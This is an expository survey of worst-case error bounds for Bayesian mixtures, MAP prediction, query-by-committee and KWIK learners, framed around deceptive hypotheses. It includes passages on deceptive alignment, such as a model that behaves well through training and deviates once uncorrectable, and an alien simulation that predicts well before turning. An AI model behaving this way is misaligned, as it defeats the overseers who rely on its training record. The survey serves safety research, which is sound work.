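# How much influence deceptive hypotheses can have in a Bayesian mixture: error bounds, querying learners and their limits

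## Bayesian mixtures, deceptive hypotheses and worst-case bounds

A Bayesian mixture predicts a sequence of events by averaging the forecasts of many hypotheses, weighting each by how plausible it seemed at the start and how well it has predicted since. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a version whose hypotheses cover every pattern that a computer program could produce. Later theorists proved that predictors of this kind make only a limited total error, however long they run.

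AI safety researchers took up those proofs because a large enough collection of hypotheses may include deceptive ones, which predict well until they carry a lot of weight and then make a false prediction when it would do damage. A bound on total error covers these false predictions along with all others, but it may be too large to be useful.

### Hypotheses and their weights

In this literature, a hypothesis is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation (or next action, when predicting a person's behaviour), given everything observed so far. A deterministic hypothesis puts all its probability on one outcome at every step, while a stochastic hypothesis spreads it over several. Before any data arrive, each hypothesis has a prior weight, which is its share of the predictor's belief, and these weights sum to one. After each observation, the predictor computes the posterior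 weights by multiplying each hypothesis's current weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

Suppose a device prints a 0 or a 1 every minute, and we have three hypotheses about it. *Coin* gives each symbol a probability of 1/2. *Steady* gives probability 1 to a 1 at every step. *Turn* agrees with *steady* for three minutes and then gives probability 1 to a 0. Their prior weights are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, and the device prints four 1s in a row. After the first 1, the weight of *coin* drops from 1/2 to 1/4, while the other two stay at 1/6 and 1/3. Dividing the three weights by their sum, 3/4, gives posterior weights of 1/3, 2/9 and 4/9. The remaining rows follow in the same way.

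| Minute | Mixture's probability for a 1, beforehand | *Coin*, afterwards | *Steady*, afterwards | *Turn*, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 50.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 44.4% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 90.0% | 11.1% | 29.6% | 59.3% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 15.8% | 84.2% | 0% |

The mixture's forecast is the average of the three hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current weights. It improves for three minutes and then goes badly wrong, because by the fourth minute *turn* holds most of the weight. One observation then rules out *turn* permanently. *Coin* loses weight gradually, because it is stochastic and allows for every outcome, so no observation can rule it out.

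Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives the general form of the mixture and its posterior weights. Each hypothesis ν has a prior weight w(ν) and assigns probability ν(x) to the whole history x. The mixture assigns x the probability ξ(x) = Σ w(ν)·ν(x), summed over all hypotheses, and the posterior weight of ν is w(ν)·ν(x) / ξ(x).

### Log loss and realizability

Theorists usually score such forecasts by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in bits. The loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2, two bits if it was 1/4, and infinite if it was zero. The mixture in the table loses 0.42, 0.26, 0.15 and 1.51 bits, or 2.34 in all. For a run of 1s of any length, the total cannot exceed 2.58 bits, the base-2 logarithm of one over *steady*'s prior weight.

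Bits are convenient because prior weights can also be expressed in them. A prior weight of 1/8 counts as three bits of loss, and each further bit halves the hypothesis's weight before rescaling. *Turn* starts one bit ahead of *steady* and stays one bit ahead until the fourth minute.

Some loss is unavoidable when the world is random. Even a forecaster who knows that a coin is fair incurs one bit of log loss on every toss. In the stochastic case, an error therefore means a gap between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, and the proofs bound only how much the predictor's loss exceeds the true hypothesis's loss.

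They also need to assume realizability, which means that the true hypothesis, the one that generates the data, is in the collection and has a prior weight above zero. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, shows why some assumption is necessary. For any predictor, there is a sequence that takes, at every step, whichever symbol the predictor rated less likely. The predictor loses at least one bit per step on that sequence, so it does no better than ignoring the data and always answering 50/50.

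Realizability, the assumption that the collection of hypotheses contains the truth, is a strong demand. Laplace estimated the chance of tomorrow's sunrise by treating each day as an independent trial with a fixed probability, and Ryabko remarks that forecasters still use models of that kind though they are obviously wrong. He proves that when the truth lies outside the collection, for some collections there is a predictor that comes arbitrarily close, on average, to the best member, while every Bayesian combination of the members stays a fixed distance behind the best member. He advises making the collection large enough to contain the truth, but a larger collection also has more room for deceptive hypotheses.

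### What makes a hypothesis deceptive

A deceptive hypothesis predicts well in order to gain weight and then predicts falsely to influence events. Its deliberate false predictions are its deviations. Some writers say "malign" or "treacherous" instead of "deceptive". *turn* is wrong but not deceptive, because a rule for producing probabilities has no motives. The worry is about hypotheses that contain a model of something that does have aims. In the discussion under Cohen (2021), *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post on an online forum, one commenter gives the example of a program that simulates an alien civilization. Its members realize that they are in a simulation, predict well so that the Bayesian updating selects them, and eventually turn on whoever relies on the predictions. There is a separate dispute about why a prior that favours simple programs might give weight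 to such an elaborate hypothesis.

*Turn* and the alien civilization gain and lose weight by the same rule, regardless of what happens inside each hypothesis. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, accordingly calls a hypothesis malign if its output is catastrophic, whether or not it contains an agent. Aims do affect when errors occur, because a deceptive hypothesis errs when doing so serves its aims, while one that is wrong by accident errs at arbitrary moments, most of them harmless. Demski concludes that a prior can be nearly optimal for prediction and still be unsafe for planning, since rare errors can be catastrophic if an adversary picks them. Worst-case bounds are therefore needed, because they hold wherever in the sequence the errors fall.

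More data do not help before a deceptive hypothesis first deviates from the true one. Until then, both give the same probability to everything that happens, so each update multiplies their weights by the same number and the ratio between them stays at its prior value. In the table, *coin* loses weight relative to *steady* as data come in, but *turn* has twice the weight of *steady* both at the start and after three minutes. It would still have twice the weight after a million minutes if it deviated later than that. The prior ratio, which is the total prior weight of deceptive hypotheses divided by the prior weight of the true one, therefore matters more than either weight alone. A deceptive hypothesis with very little prior weight can be a serious problem if the true hypothesis has even less.

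Much the same problem, called inner alignment, arises with trained neural networks. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for the question of whether the model that training selects pursues the goal that training rewarded. Bayesian updating corresponds to training, and the hypotheses to the candidate models.

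Hubinger's later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), illustrates the role of the prior with a case that involves no deception. A network learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, and then the colours are swapped. A rule based on colour and a rule based on shape do equally well in training, so which one the network learns depends on the training process's built-in biases. In practice, it learns the colour rule. He argues that the same holds for a deceptive model and an honest one that behave identically throughout training.

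### Training that ends and training that continues

Engineers usually train a machine learning model, then stop changing it and put it to use, so a deceptive model has an obvious moment to wait for, the end of training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and the trainers can modify the robot only after each of the first two. If it heads for B in the first run, they modify it to seek A from then on, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it can reach B in the remaining three.

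Online learning has no such boundary. The learner updates after each new piece of data, and every error counts from the first step. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prefer this setting because a learner's actions change the situations it will meet, so deployment may come to look nothing like training. They concede the drawback that training never ends and somebody has to remain available to supply the right answers.

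In his talk, Hubinger responds to the suggestion that online learning removes the problem. He expects that people will sooner or later put a system where it could do something catastrophic before any correction reaches it. Everything before that point is then effectively training, and everything after it is deployment. This seems right, since continued updating penalizes a deviation only after it has happened. But the online setting does allow a different kind of theorem. A guarantee about average performance on training data no longer applies when the situations change, whereas a bound on errors over the learner's whole life covers deviations whenever they occur.

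Cohen and colleagues want events throughout the imitator's life to unfold roughly as they would have if the human had been acting all along. They point out that it isn't enough for errors to shrink towards zero in the long run, because one early mistake can change the course of events. Earlier formal work on imitation avoided this problem by assuming an environment that restarts. They give the example of a driving program, which can learn by crashing if it gets a new car after every crash, but not if it has only one car.

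### Errors, harm and queries

People discussing these results tend to conflate the number of errors, the harm one error does, and the number of times the learner has to ask a human for help.

The classical theorems limit the number of errors, but their guarantees differ in strength. Much of online learning theory requires only that the average error per step approach zero. A learner that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on meets that standard, even though it never stops making errors. After a million steps it has made a thousand errors, or one per thousand steps, and the rate keeps falling. A mistake bound is stronger because it limits the total number of errors over an unlimited future.

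Neither guarantee measures harm. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (2003), Hutter turns error bounds into bounds on loss, but besides realizability he assumes that the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1 and that the predictor's decisions do not influence the environment. A deceptive hypothesis is dangerous exactly when those conditions fail and one wrong prediction leads to an action that does enormous, lasting harm. Cohen and colleagues doubt that any fixed ceiling on harm is realistic. If a human demonstrator would have let something happen only once in a billion times, there may be a very good reason for that, and an imitator that raises the chance to one per cent does far worse than one that raises a one per cent risk to two.

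Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make the same criticism of learning theory in general, nearly all of which assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. They want the total chance of catastrophe to go to zero, whereas the usual theory would require this only of the average chance per step, a much weaker condition. Suppose the chance of an irreparable accident is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. The average risk per step goes to zero, but the chance of getting through a thousand steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 1000/1001 = 1/1001.

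Queries are steps at which the learner asks a human to act or answer in its place. They can make the learner safer, but an error bound means little without knowing how often the learner asks. A learner that defers to the human at every step imitates perfectly but saves no work. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove a limit on querying as well as on error. A deceptive hypothesis can also do damage by causing queries. If the learner acts only when its leading hypotheses agree, one that cannot make the learner accept a false prediction can still disagree with the others, and each disagreement takes up human time.

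A deterministic deceptive hypothesis, like *turn*, loses all its weight the first time it deviates from the truth. A stochastic one can deviate repeatedly because it loses weight gradually. Suppose that the true probability of some event is 90 per cent at every step and that the deceptive hypothesis starts with about a thousand times the weight of the truth, a lead of ten bits. Each time it forecasts 10 per cent instead of 90, it loses about 2.5 bits to the truth on average, so four such forecasts bring it level. If it forecasts 80 per cent instead, it loses only about a twentieth of a bit per step and keeps its lead for nearly 190 steps. The size of the initial lead limits how much the forecasts can deviate from the truth in total, but the deviations can come at any step, and the harm depends on when they come.

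## 1964 to 2005: how many errors a Bayesian mixture can make

### Halving and weighted majority

The easiest mistake bound to prove concerns deterministic hypotheses that answer yes or no. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, analysed the halving algorithm. It keeps a list of every hypothesis that has been right so far, answers each question with the majority of that list, and then removes the hypotheses that were wrong. When the learner makes a mistake, at least half the hypotheses on the list were wrong, so the list shrinks by at least half. Because the true hypothesis is never removed, a list of N hypotheses can halve at most log2 N times. The learner therefore makes at most log2 N mistakes, which is 19 for a million hypotheses.

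Some collections of hypotheses lead to far fewer mistakes than the bound allows. Littlestone gives the example of hypotheses that each answer yes to exactly one question and no to all others. The majority answers no until its first mistake, which identifies the true hypothesis, so it never makes a second. For other collections the bound is exact. For example, 1,024 hypotheses can cover every possible pattern of ten yes-or-no answers. Whatever a learner guesses, one of these hypotheses gives the opposite answer at every step, so no learner can guarantee fewer than ten mistakes.

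Discarding a hypothesis after one error is too harsh if the data are noisy or no hypothesis is perfect. Littlestone and Warmuth (1991), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, instead gave each hypothesis a weight. The learner chooses the answer with more total weight, and after it makes a mistake, it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis that was wrong by a fixed factor β (0 ≤ β < 1).

Suppose β is 1/2. When the learner makes a mistake, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side. That weight is halved, so the total falls to at most three quarters of its old value. A hypothesis that has made m errors still has at least (1/2)^m of its starting weight, and the total cannot be smaller than the weight of any one hypothesis. If N hypotheses each start with weight 1 and the learner makes M mistakes, then (3/4)^M × N ≥ (1/2)^m, which gives M ≤ 2.41 × (log2 N + m). With a million hypotheses,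 the best of which makes ten errors, the learner makes at most 72 mistakes.

This is close to Bayesian updating. If every hypothesis gives its preferred answer a probability of 2/3, then each time a hypothesis is wrong, it loses half its weight relative to one that was right, which matches β = 1/2. Setting β to 0 gives the halving algorithm.

The starting weights can also be unequal. Littlestone and Warmuth note that the proof still works with log2(1/w) in place of log2 N, where w is the share of the total starting weight held by the hypothesis in question. The bound then depends on that share rather than on the number of hypotheses, so the collection can be infinite. For example, the hypothesis numbered i can have weight 1/(i(i+1)), since these weights sum to one. If the thousandth hypothesis is perfect and β is 0, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. Barzdin and Freivalds had proved a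 bound of similar size in the early 1970s.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 Solomonoff had already proposed weights for a far larger collection. If a coin toss decides each bit of a program for a universal computer, which can run any program, a particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(-l). Solomonoff's universal prior gives a sequence x the sum of 2^(-l) over all programs whose output begins with x. *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) states that this sum equals, up to a constant factor, a Bayesian mixture in which each hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^(-K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Theorists now call K the Kolmogorov complexity, although, according to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff introduced it as an auxiliary concept while developing his prior.

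The lengths depend on the choice of computer, but only up to a constant. If a 50-bit program can translate from one computer's language to another's, then switching computers adds at most 50 bits to the length of any hypothesis, and at most 50 to a mistake bound of the form log2(1/w). A 50-bit difference changes the prior weight by a factor of about 10^15, which matters in practice even though the constant is a minor detail in theory.

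With this prior, realizability requires only that some program could calculate the true probabilities. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter considers this a very weak assumption, because all valid physical theories are computable to arbitrary precision. However, no computer can calculate the mixture itself. It can approximate the mixture as closely as one likes, but one cannot fix the precision in advance.

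In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. For a sequence of 0s and 1s, the error at each step is the squared difference between the mixture's probability for a 1 and the true probability. The expected sum of these errors over all steps is at most ½ × ln 2 × K, give or take a constant, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true hypothesis. This is about 0.35 for each bit of the program.

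### From prior weight to total error

The proof works for any countable collection of hypotheses and any positive prior weights. Here μ is the true hypothesis, w is its prior weight, and ξ is the mixture.

The mixture's probability for a sequence x is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of them is w·μ(x). Therefore

ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x).

If the truth has a prior weight of 1/8 and gives a sequence a probability of 1/1,000, the mixture gives that sequence a probability of at least 1/8,000. For a truth with prior weight w, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the truth's by at most log2(1/w) bits. The rest of the proof uses natural logarithms, which measure loss in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats), so the limit becomes ln(1/w).

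The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so this excess loss is a sum of one term per step, ln(μ(a)/ξ(a)), where a is the symbol that occurred and both probabilities take the history into account. Averaging the term over the symbols that might have occurred, with their true probabilities, gives

KL = Σ μ(a)·ln(μ(a)/ξ(a)).

At each step, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the mixture's forecast from the true one is the expected extra log loss from using the mixture's forecast instead of the true one. The expected KL divergences add up to at most ln(1/w) over the whole sequence, however long it is.

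KL divergence is zero when the two forecasts agree and positive otherwise. On a particular sequence, the mixture may by chance predict better than the truth for a while, but its expected cumulative loss relative to the truth never decreases. Each bad forecast adds to this expected loss, and the total cannot exceed a fixed bound.

For any two forecasts, the squared differences between their probabilities for each possible symbol add up to at most the KL divergence. For example, if the true probability of a 1 is 90 per cent and the mixture gives it 50 per cent, the squares sum to 0.32 and the KL divergence is 0.37. The expected total squared error is therefore also at most ln(1/w). Solomonoff's bound is half this because he counted the gap for only one of the two symbols, and the gap is the same for both.

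When the truth is deterministic, Hutter has a shorter argument. Suppose the learner always guesses the symbol with the highest probability under the mixture. If the guess is wrong, the mixture gave the correct symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss on that symbol is at least one bit. The true hypothesis has zero log loss, so the mixture's total log loss is at most log2(1/w) bits, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The learner therefore makes at most log2(1/w) mistakes. With N equally weighted hypotheses, this equals log2 N, which is the halving bound.

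The derivation does not refer to the other hypotheses. Deceptive hypotheses can cause as many errors as the bound allows, but they can raise the bound only by leaving less prior weight for the true hypothesis.

### The budget for a weight of 2^(-100)

Suppose the truth has a prior weight of 2^(-100), as it would under the universal prior if its shortest program were 100 bits long. Although this weight is less than one part in 10^30, the error bounds are modest.

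| What the bound limits | Formula | Limit when w = 2^(-100) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra log loss compared with the truth, on any sequence | log2(1/w) | 100 bits |
| Wrong guesses, if the truth is deterministic | log2(1/w) | 100 |
| Total squared error, in expectation | ln(1/w) | 69.3 |
| Steps at which the forecast for a 1 is off by more than 10 percentage points, in expectation | ln(1/w) / (2 × 0.1²) | 3,466 |
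| Steps at which it is off by more than 1 percentage point, in expectation | ln(1/w) / (2 × 0.01²) | 346,574 |

An unlucky run can exceed the last three limits, but the chance that it exceeds a given one by a factor of 100 is at most 1 per cent.

A hundred bits is about thirteen characters of text, and a hypothesis that describes something complicated will need many more bits. If the shortest program for the true hypothesis is a megabyte long, the bound on wrong guesses is eight million.

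Wrong guesses are harder to limit when the truth is stochastic. If the truth always gives one of two symbols a probability of 90 per cent, the mixture can rank the other as more likely only when its forecast is off by at least 40 points, which happens at no more than 217 steps in expectation. Each such step raises the chance of a wrong guess from 10 to 90 per cent, so the mixture adds at most 173 wrong guesses in total. If the true probabilities are nearer to even, ranking the wrong symbol as more likely raises the chance of a wrong guess by less each time but can happen much more often.

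Hutter's general theorem therefore allows the number of extra wrong guesses to grow without a fixed limit. If S is the total squared error and E is the number of wrong guesses an informed predictor would expect to make, the mixture makes at most 2S + 2√(E·S) more. By a slightly tighter form of the bound, when S is 69.3 and the informed predictor makes 100,000 wrong guesses, the mixture adds at most about 5,300. When the informed predictor makes ten million, the mixture adds at most about 53,000. As a share of the total, this maximum falls from 5 per cent to half a per cent. Hutter shows that no predictor can do substantially better in every case.

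His bound for decisions has the same form. His example is a person choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella brings a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, while sunglasses bring no loss in sunshine and a loss of 1 in rain. The umbrella is the better choice when the chance of rain exceeds 12.5 per cent. A forecast of 10 per cent when the truth is 15 leads to the wrong choice and an expected extra loss of 0.02. A forecast of 50 per cent when the truth is 90 is a much larger error, but it adds no loss because the person still takes the umbrella.

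Solomonoff's theorem concerned sequences of 0s and 1s, and *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extended the results to any finite set of symbols. Hutter explains that writing each symbol as a string of bits would not have been enough, because the predictor would have to predict the whole string before seeing any of it. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* adds a case in which the learner predicts an output from a given input. The total error, on a related measure, is again at most ln(1/w) for any sequence of inputs, so the learner doesn't need a theory of where the inputs come from.

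### What holds without realizability

The limit on log loss is much more general than the limit on squared error, and it holds even if none of the hypotheses is true. The inequality ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x) also holds if we replace μ with any other hypothesis in the collection and w with that hypothesis's prior weight. So on every sequence, including one chosen by an adversary, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of each hypothesis by at most the base-2 logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight.

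Convergence does require the true hypothesis to be in the collection, because the proof averages over outcomes using the true hypothesis's probabilities. Suppose the collection contains two biased coins, one that gives a 1 a probability of 25 per cent and one that gives it 75 per cent, each with a prior weight of 1/2. The data come from a fair coin. Every 1 triples the weight of the second hypothesis relative to the first, and every 0 does the reverse. The lead keeps switching between them, and most of the time one hypothesis has nearly all the weight. The mixture therefore usually forecasts close to 25 or close to 75 per cent, when the right answer is 50. Its total log loss is never more than one bit above that of the better hypothesis, but its excess over the log loss of the true probabilities grows by about a fifth of a bit per step, without limit.

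*MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* says, citing earlier work, that learning may "fail very badly" when the hypothesis class does not contain the truth, both for Bayesian mixtures and for methods that choose a single hypothesis.

Leaving the truth out of the collection can be harmless if a close enough neighbour is in it. Hutter's bound applies if the KL divergence between the two, summed over the whole sequence, never exceeds a constant c. The mixture's total divergence from the truth is then at most c plus ln(1/w), where w is now the neighbour's prior weight. The limit on the summed divergence is demanding. If the true chance of a 1 is 60 per cent and the neighbour gives it 50 per cent, the divergence is only 0.02 nats per step, but about 20,000 nats after a million steps. The neighbour's forecasts must become practically perfect, so even a small, steady bias violates the condition.

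### Predicting with the single best hypothesis

Averaging over a large collection of hypotheses usually takes too much computation, so a common shortcut is to predict with only the hypothesis of highest posterior weight. This is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) prediction. It is also called minimum description length (MDL) prediction, because a hypothesis with a high posterior weight gives a short combined description of itself and the data. Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, point out that much of machine learning works this way, at least approximately. Someone who trains a neural network with a penalty on complexity, then predicts with that network alone, is in effect searching for the MAP hypothesis within some class.

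They prove that MAP prediction also converges to the truth, but the bound on its total squared error is of order 1/w instead of ln(1/w). When w is 2^(-100), 1/w is about 10^30 and ln(1/w) is about 69.

Their example has 1,000 hypotheses and a sequence made up entirely of 1s. The true hypothesis predicts a 1 at every step. Of the other 999, the first predicts only 0s, the second predicts one 1 and then 0s, the third predicts two 1s and then 0s, and so on. Poland and Hutter give all the hypotheses equal prior weights, but the errors are easiest to follow if each false hypothesis has slightly more weight than the next and the true hypothesis has the least. The MAP learner then uses the first hypothesis, which fails at the first step, then the second, which fails at the second step, and so on. It makes 999 mistakes before it reaches the true hypothesis.

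A learner that predicts the symbol with the highest probability under the mixture makes only one mistake on the same data. At the first step, 999 of the 1,000 hypotheses correctly predict a 1 and outweigh the one that doesn't. The same happens at every later step until only two hypotheses are left. The learner then makes its one mistake, because the slightly heavier hypothesis is wrong. MAP prediction errs whenever the heaviest hypothesis is wrong, even if it has only a tenth of a per cent of the total weight, whereas a mixture errs only if the hypotheses that predict the wrong symbol together have about half the weight.

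MAP's extra error comes from how it scores a sequence. It uses the largest of the products w(ν)·ν(x), where the mixture uses their sum. The largest product is still at least w·μ(x), so this contributes ln(1/w) to the bound, as before. But a different hypothesis may be best for each possible next symbol, and then the scores of the continuations add up to more than the score of the sequence so far. Poland and Hutter first analyse a version of MAP that finds the best hypothesis separately for each next symbol and scales the scores down until they sum to one. Over all steps, this scaling adds at most 1/w to the expected error. The usual version, which picks one hypothesis and uses its forecast, has a bound of the same order.

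These are worst cases, and real collections may lead to less error. Poland and Hutter note that MAP prediction and the mixture can behave similarly when observations are independent draws from one distribution and the prior is reasonable. However, even some collections that contain only biased coins reach the 1/w bound, so simplicity alone does not prevent large errors. For neural networks trained by gradient descent, the theorem does not determine where the error falls in the wide range between the two bounds, even if such training approximates MAP.

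### How far the true hypothesis can fall

A learner that ignores hypotheses with little posterior weight may also ignore the true one. A deterministic true hypothesis can't lose weight, because it gives probability 1 to everything that happens, but a stochastic one can lose weight through unlucky observations.

In the example from the previous section, suppose the device's output comes from tossing a fair coin, so *coin* is the true hypothesis, with a prior weight of 1/2. Its inverse weight, one divided by the weight, is 2. If the first toss gives a 1, the weight of *coin* falls to 1/3 and its inverse rises to 3. A 0 rules out both rivals, so the inverse falls to 1. The two results are equally likely, so the expected inverse weight after the toss is still 2.

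In the general case, each observation a multiplies the truth's posterior weight by μ(a)/ξ(a), so it multiplies the inverse of that weight by ξ(a)/μ(a). The expected value of this second factor under the truth is Σ μ(a)·ξ(a)/μ(a), summed over the symbols with μ(a) > 0. The μ(a) cancel, which leaves the mixture's total probability for those symbols, which is at most 1. The inverse posterior weight of the truth therefore never rises in expectation.

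Ville's inequality applies to any quantity that is never negative and never rises in expectation. The probability that it ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. For example, suppose a gambler who cannot borrow starts with £1, plays games that are fair or worse, and stops on reaching £c. No strategy can raise the gambler's expected fortune above £1. If the gambler reaches £c with probability p, that outcome contributes p·c to the expected fortune, so p is at most 1/c.

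With c = 1/δ, this means that the probability of the truth's posterior weight falling below δ times its prior weight at any point in the learner's life is at most δ. In the example, *coin* falls to 11.1 per cent, or 0.22 times its prior weight, if the first three tosses all give 1s. By Ville's inequality, the chance of its ever falling that low is at most 22 per cent, and the actual chance is one in eight. A truth with a prior weight of 2^(-100) has at most about one chance in a thousand of ever falling below 2^(-110).

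A learner can therefore ignore every hypothesis whose posterior weight is below a cutoff α, chosen well below w, and with probability at least 1 − α/w it will never ignore the truth. Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form for their imitation learner. By the same calculation, the ratio of the deceptive hypotheses' total posterior weight to the truth's posterior weight has at most a 1/c chance of ever exceeding c times its prior value.

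### When the errors fall and what they cost

The theorems bound the total error but not when the errors occur. Littlestone makes this point about his own bound. An adversary who controls the questions can repeat one of them as often as he likes before asking one that the learner can't yet answer, so all the mistakes may still come after a long record without any. Poland and Hutter make a related point about squared error. If it shrank at every step, a finite total would force it to fall faster than 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far. Usually it doesn't shrink at every step, so it can stay near zero for a very long time and then jump. A deceptive hypothesis can cause such a late jump as long as it and the hypotheses that agree with it have enough weight.

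The bounds also count every error equally, except for Hutter's bound for decisions, which caps each loss at 1. If the largest possible single loss is B instead, the limit on total loss grows in proportion. Suppose the truth is deterministic and has prior weight 2^(-100), and a learner who knew it would lose nothing. A learner who doesn't know it can make up to 100 wrong guesses and lose up to 100 × B. That guarantee is useful if B is the price of an umbrella. But if a wrong guess can open a dam's floodgates above a town, the theorem allows up to 100 such disasters, and the first could come after years of perfect forecasts.

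## 1992 to 2016: learners that ask when their hypotheses disagree

If a wrong guess could open a dam's floodgates, the learner should leave some decisions to a person. An obvious rule is to ask the person when the hypotheses that fit the data disagree. If they all give the same answer and one of them is true, that answer is right. If they disagree, the person's answer will rule out at least one of them.

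### Query by committee

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) describes an algorithm based on this idea, though its purpose was to save labelling work rather than prevent accidents. The learner draws a committee at random from the hypotheses that agree with every answer so far. It looks for a question on which half the committee predicts yes and half predicts no, and asks a teacher for the answer. The learner then rules out every hypothesis that got the question wrong and draws a new committee from the rest. If the committee is large, an even split means that the answer will rule out about half of the remaining hypotheses, so each answer provides nearly one bit of information.

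Their simplest example is a guessing game. The teacher has a hidden number between 0 and 1 and tells the learner whether it is higher or lower than any number the learner names. After P questions chosen at random, the learner's average chance of mispredicting the next reply is 2/(3(P+2)). This chance falls slowly because most random questions soon land outside the interval that could still contain the number. If each question halves that interval, the chance of error is 2^(-P)/3. An error rate of one in a thousand takes 665 random questions or 9 halving ones, and a rate of one in a million takes about 667,000 random questions or 19 halving ones.

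A learner that uses a committee of hypotheses has to go through unlabelled questions until it finds one on which they disagree, and the number it goes through grows in inverse proportion to its error. This is acceptable if unlabelled questions are plentiful and answers are hard to get.

In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) proved a general bound for a committee of two hypotheses. For each input, the learner draws two of the remaining hypotheses with probabilities proportional to their prior weights. It asks for the label if the two disagree and discards the input otherwise. It stops after a long enough run of inputs without a disagreement.

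The proof compares the information in all the labels with the information gained from queries. The information in the labels of the first m inputs grows at most in proportion to d·log m, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. If each query brings at least g bits on average, the number of queries among those m inputs grows at most in proportion to (d/g)·log m, so queries become rarer. To bring the error below ε, the learner has to examine roughly 1/ε inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the number of queries grows only with log(1/ε).

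The constants are large. If d is 10, g is 0.67 bits and the guarantee must hold with 99 per cent probability, the theorem's limit is about 4,000 queries for an error of 1 per cent. Reducing the error to 0.01 per cent raises this limit only to about 4,800, but raises the limit on unlabelled inputs from about 115 million to 17 billion.

The result depends on several assumptions. The inputs must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the final error is an average over that same distribution. The labels must be noise-free. The true hypothesis must be a random draw from the learner's prior, although Freund and colleagues show that a prior that is wrong by a bounded factor adds relatively few queries. The queries must also keep providing information. Freund and colleagues prove that they do for perceptrons, which label an input yes or no according to which side of a flat boundary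 it falls on, when the inputs and the prior are close to uniform.

Gaining information does not guarantee a low error, because the information may concern only part of what the learner has to predict. In one of their examples there are two hidden numbers, each relevant to half the inputs. A learner that picks its own questions can keep halving the interval around the first number, gaining a full bit each time, without ever asking about the second, so its error never falls below one in six.

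These assumptions leave room for deceptive hypotheses. One that deviates on a single input in a million will probably survive until the learner stops asking. The theorem allows this because such a hypothesis has a very low average error, but a low average gives no protection if an adversary chooses the later inputs. A committee drawn by weight can also miss a true hypothesis that has little weight. Suppose the true hypothesis has 1 per cent of the weight and all the others give the same false answer. Two random members then disagree only 2 per cent of the time, and both are wrong 98 per cent of the time.

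### Learners that must never err

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) dropped the assumption of random inputs. They were interested in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and its choices affect what data it gets. In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly crosses a network to find the cheapest of three paths. It tries the middle path, which costs 13, and fits a formula to the costs it has seen. The formula predicts that the top path costs 14, so the agent stays on the middle path and never discovers that the top one costs 12. If it had distinguished the costs it could deduce from those it was guessing, it would have had a reason to try the top path.

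Their framework is called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". An adversary may choose both the true hypothesis and every input. At each step, the learner must either answer or say "I don't know", and it sees the correct answer only in the second case. One wrong answer makes the whole run a failure. The aim is to limit how often the learner says "I don't know".

With N deterministic hypotheses, one of which is true, the learner outputs "I don't know" at most N − 1 times. It keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit every answer it has seen. If they all agree on the current input, it gives their answer, which must be right because the true hypothesis is on the list. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know" and receives the correct answer, which removes at least one wrong hypothesis from the list. The true hypothesis is never removed, so this can happen at most N − 1 times before it is the only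 one left.

Each mistake by the halving algorithm removes at least half of its remaining hypotheses, but each "I don't know" from the KWIK learner may remove only one. With a million hypotheses, the halving algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes, and the KWIK learner says "I don't know" at most 999,999 times.

Some collections reach the larger limit. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) describes one that Littlestone had also used, in which each hypothesis answers yes to exactly one question. The halving algorithm makes at most one mistake on this collection, but a learner that is not allowed to make mistakes has to say "I don't know" to every new question until it finds the one whose answer is yes or only one candidate is left.

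The number of questions needed to be certain also depends on who chooses them. Suppose the hidden number is a whole number from 1 to a million, and each question has the form "Is it greater than x?"

| Who picks the questions | May the learner err? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The learner | No | 20 queries |
| Chance | No | About 27 queries on average, however long it runs |
| An adversary | Yes | At most 19 mistakes |
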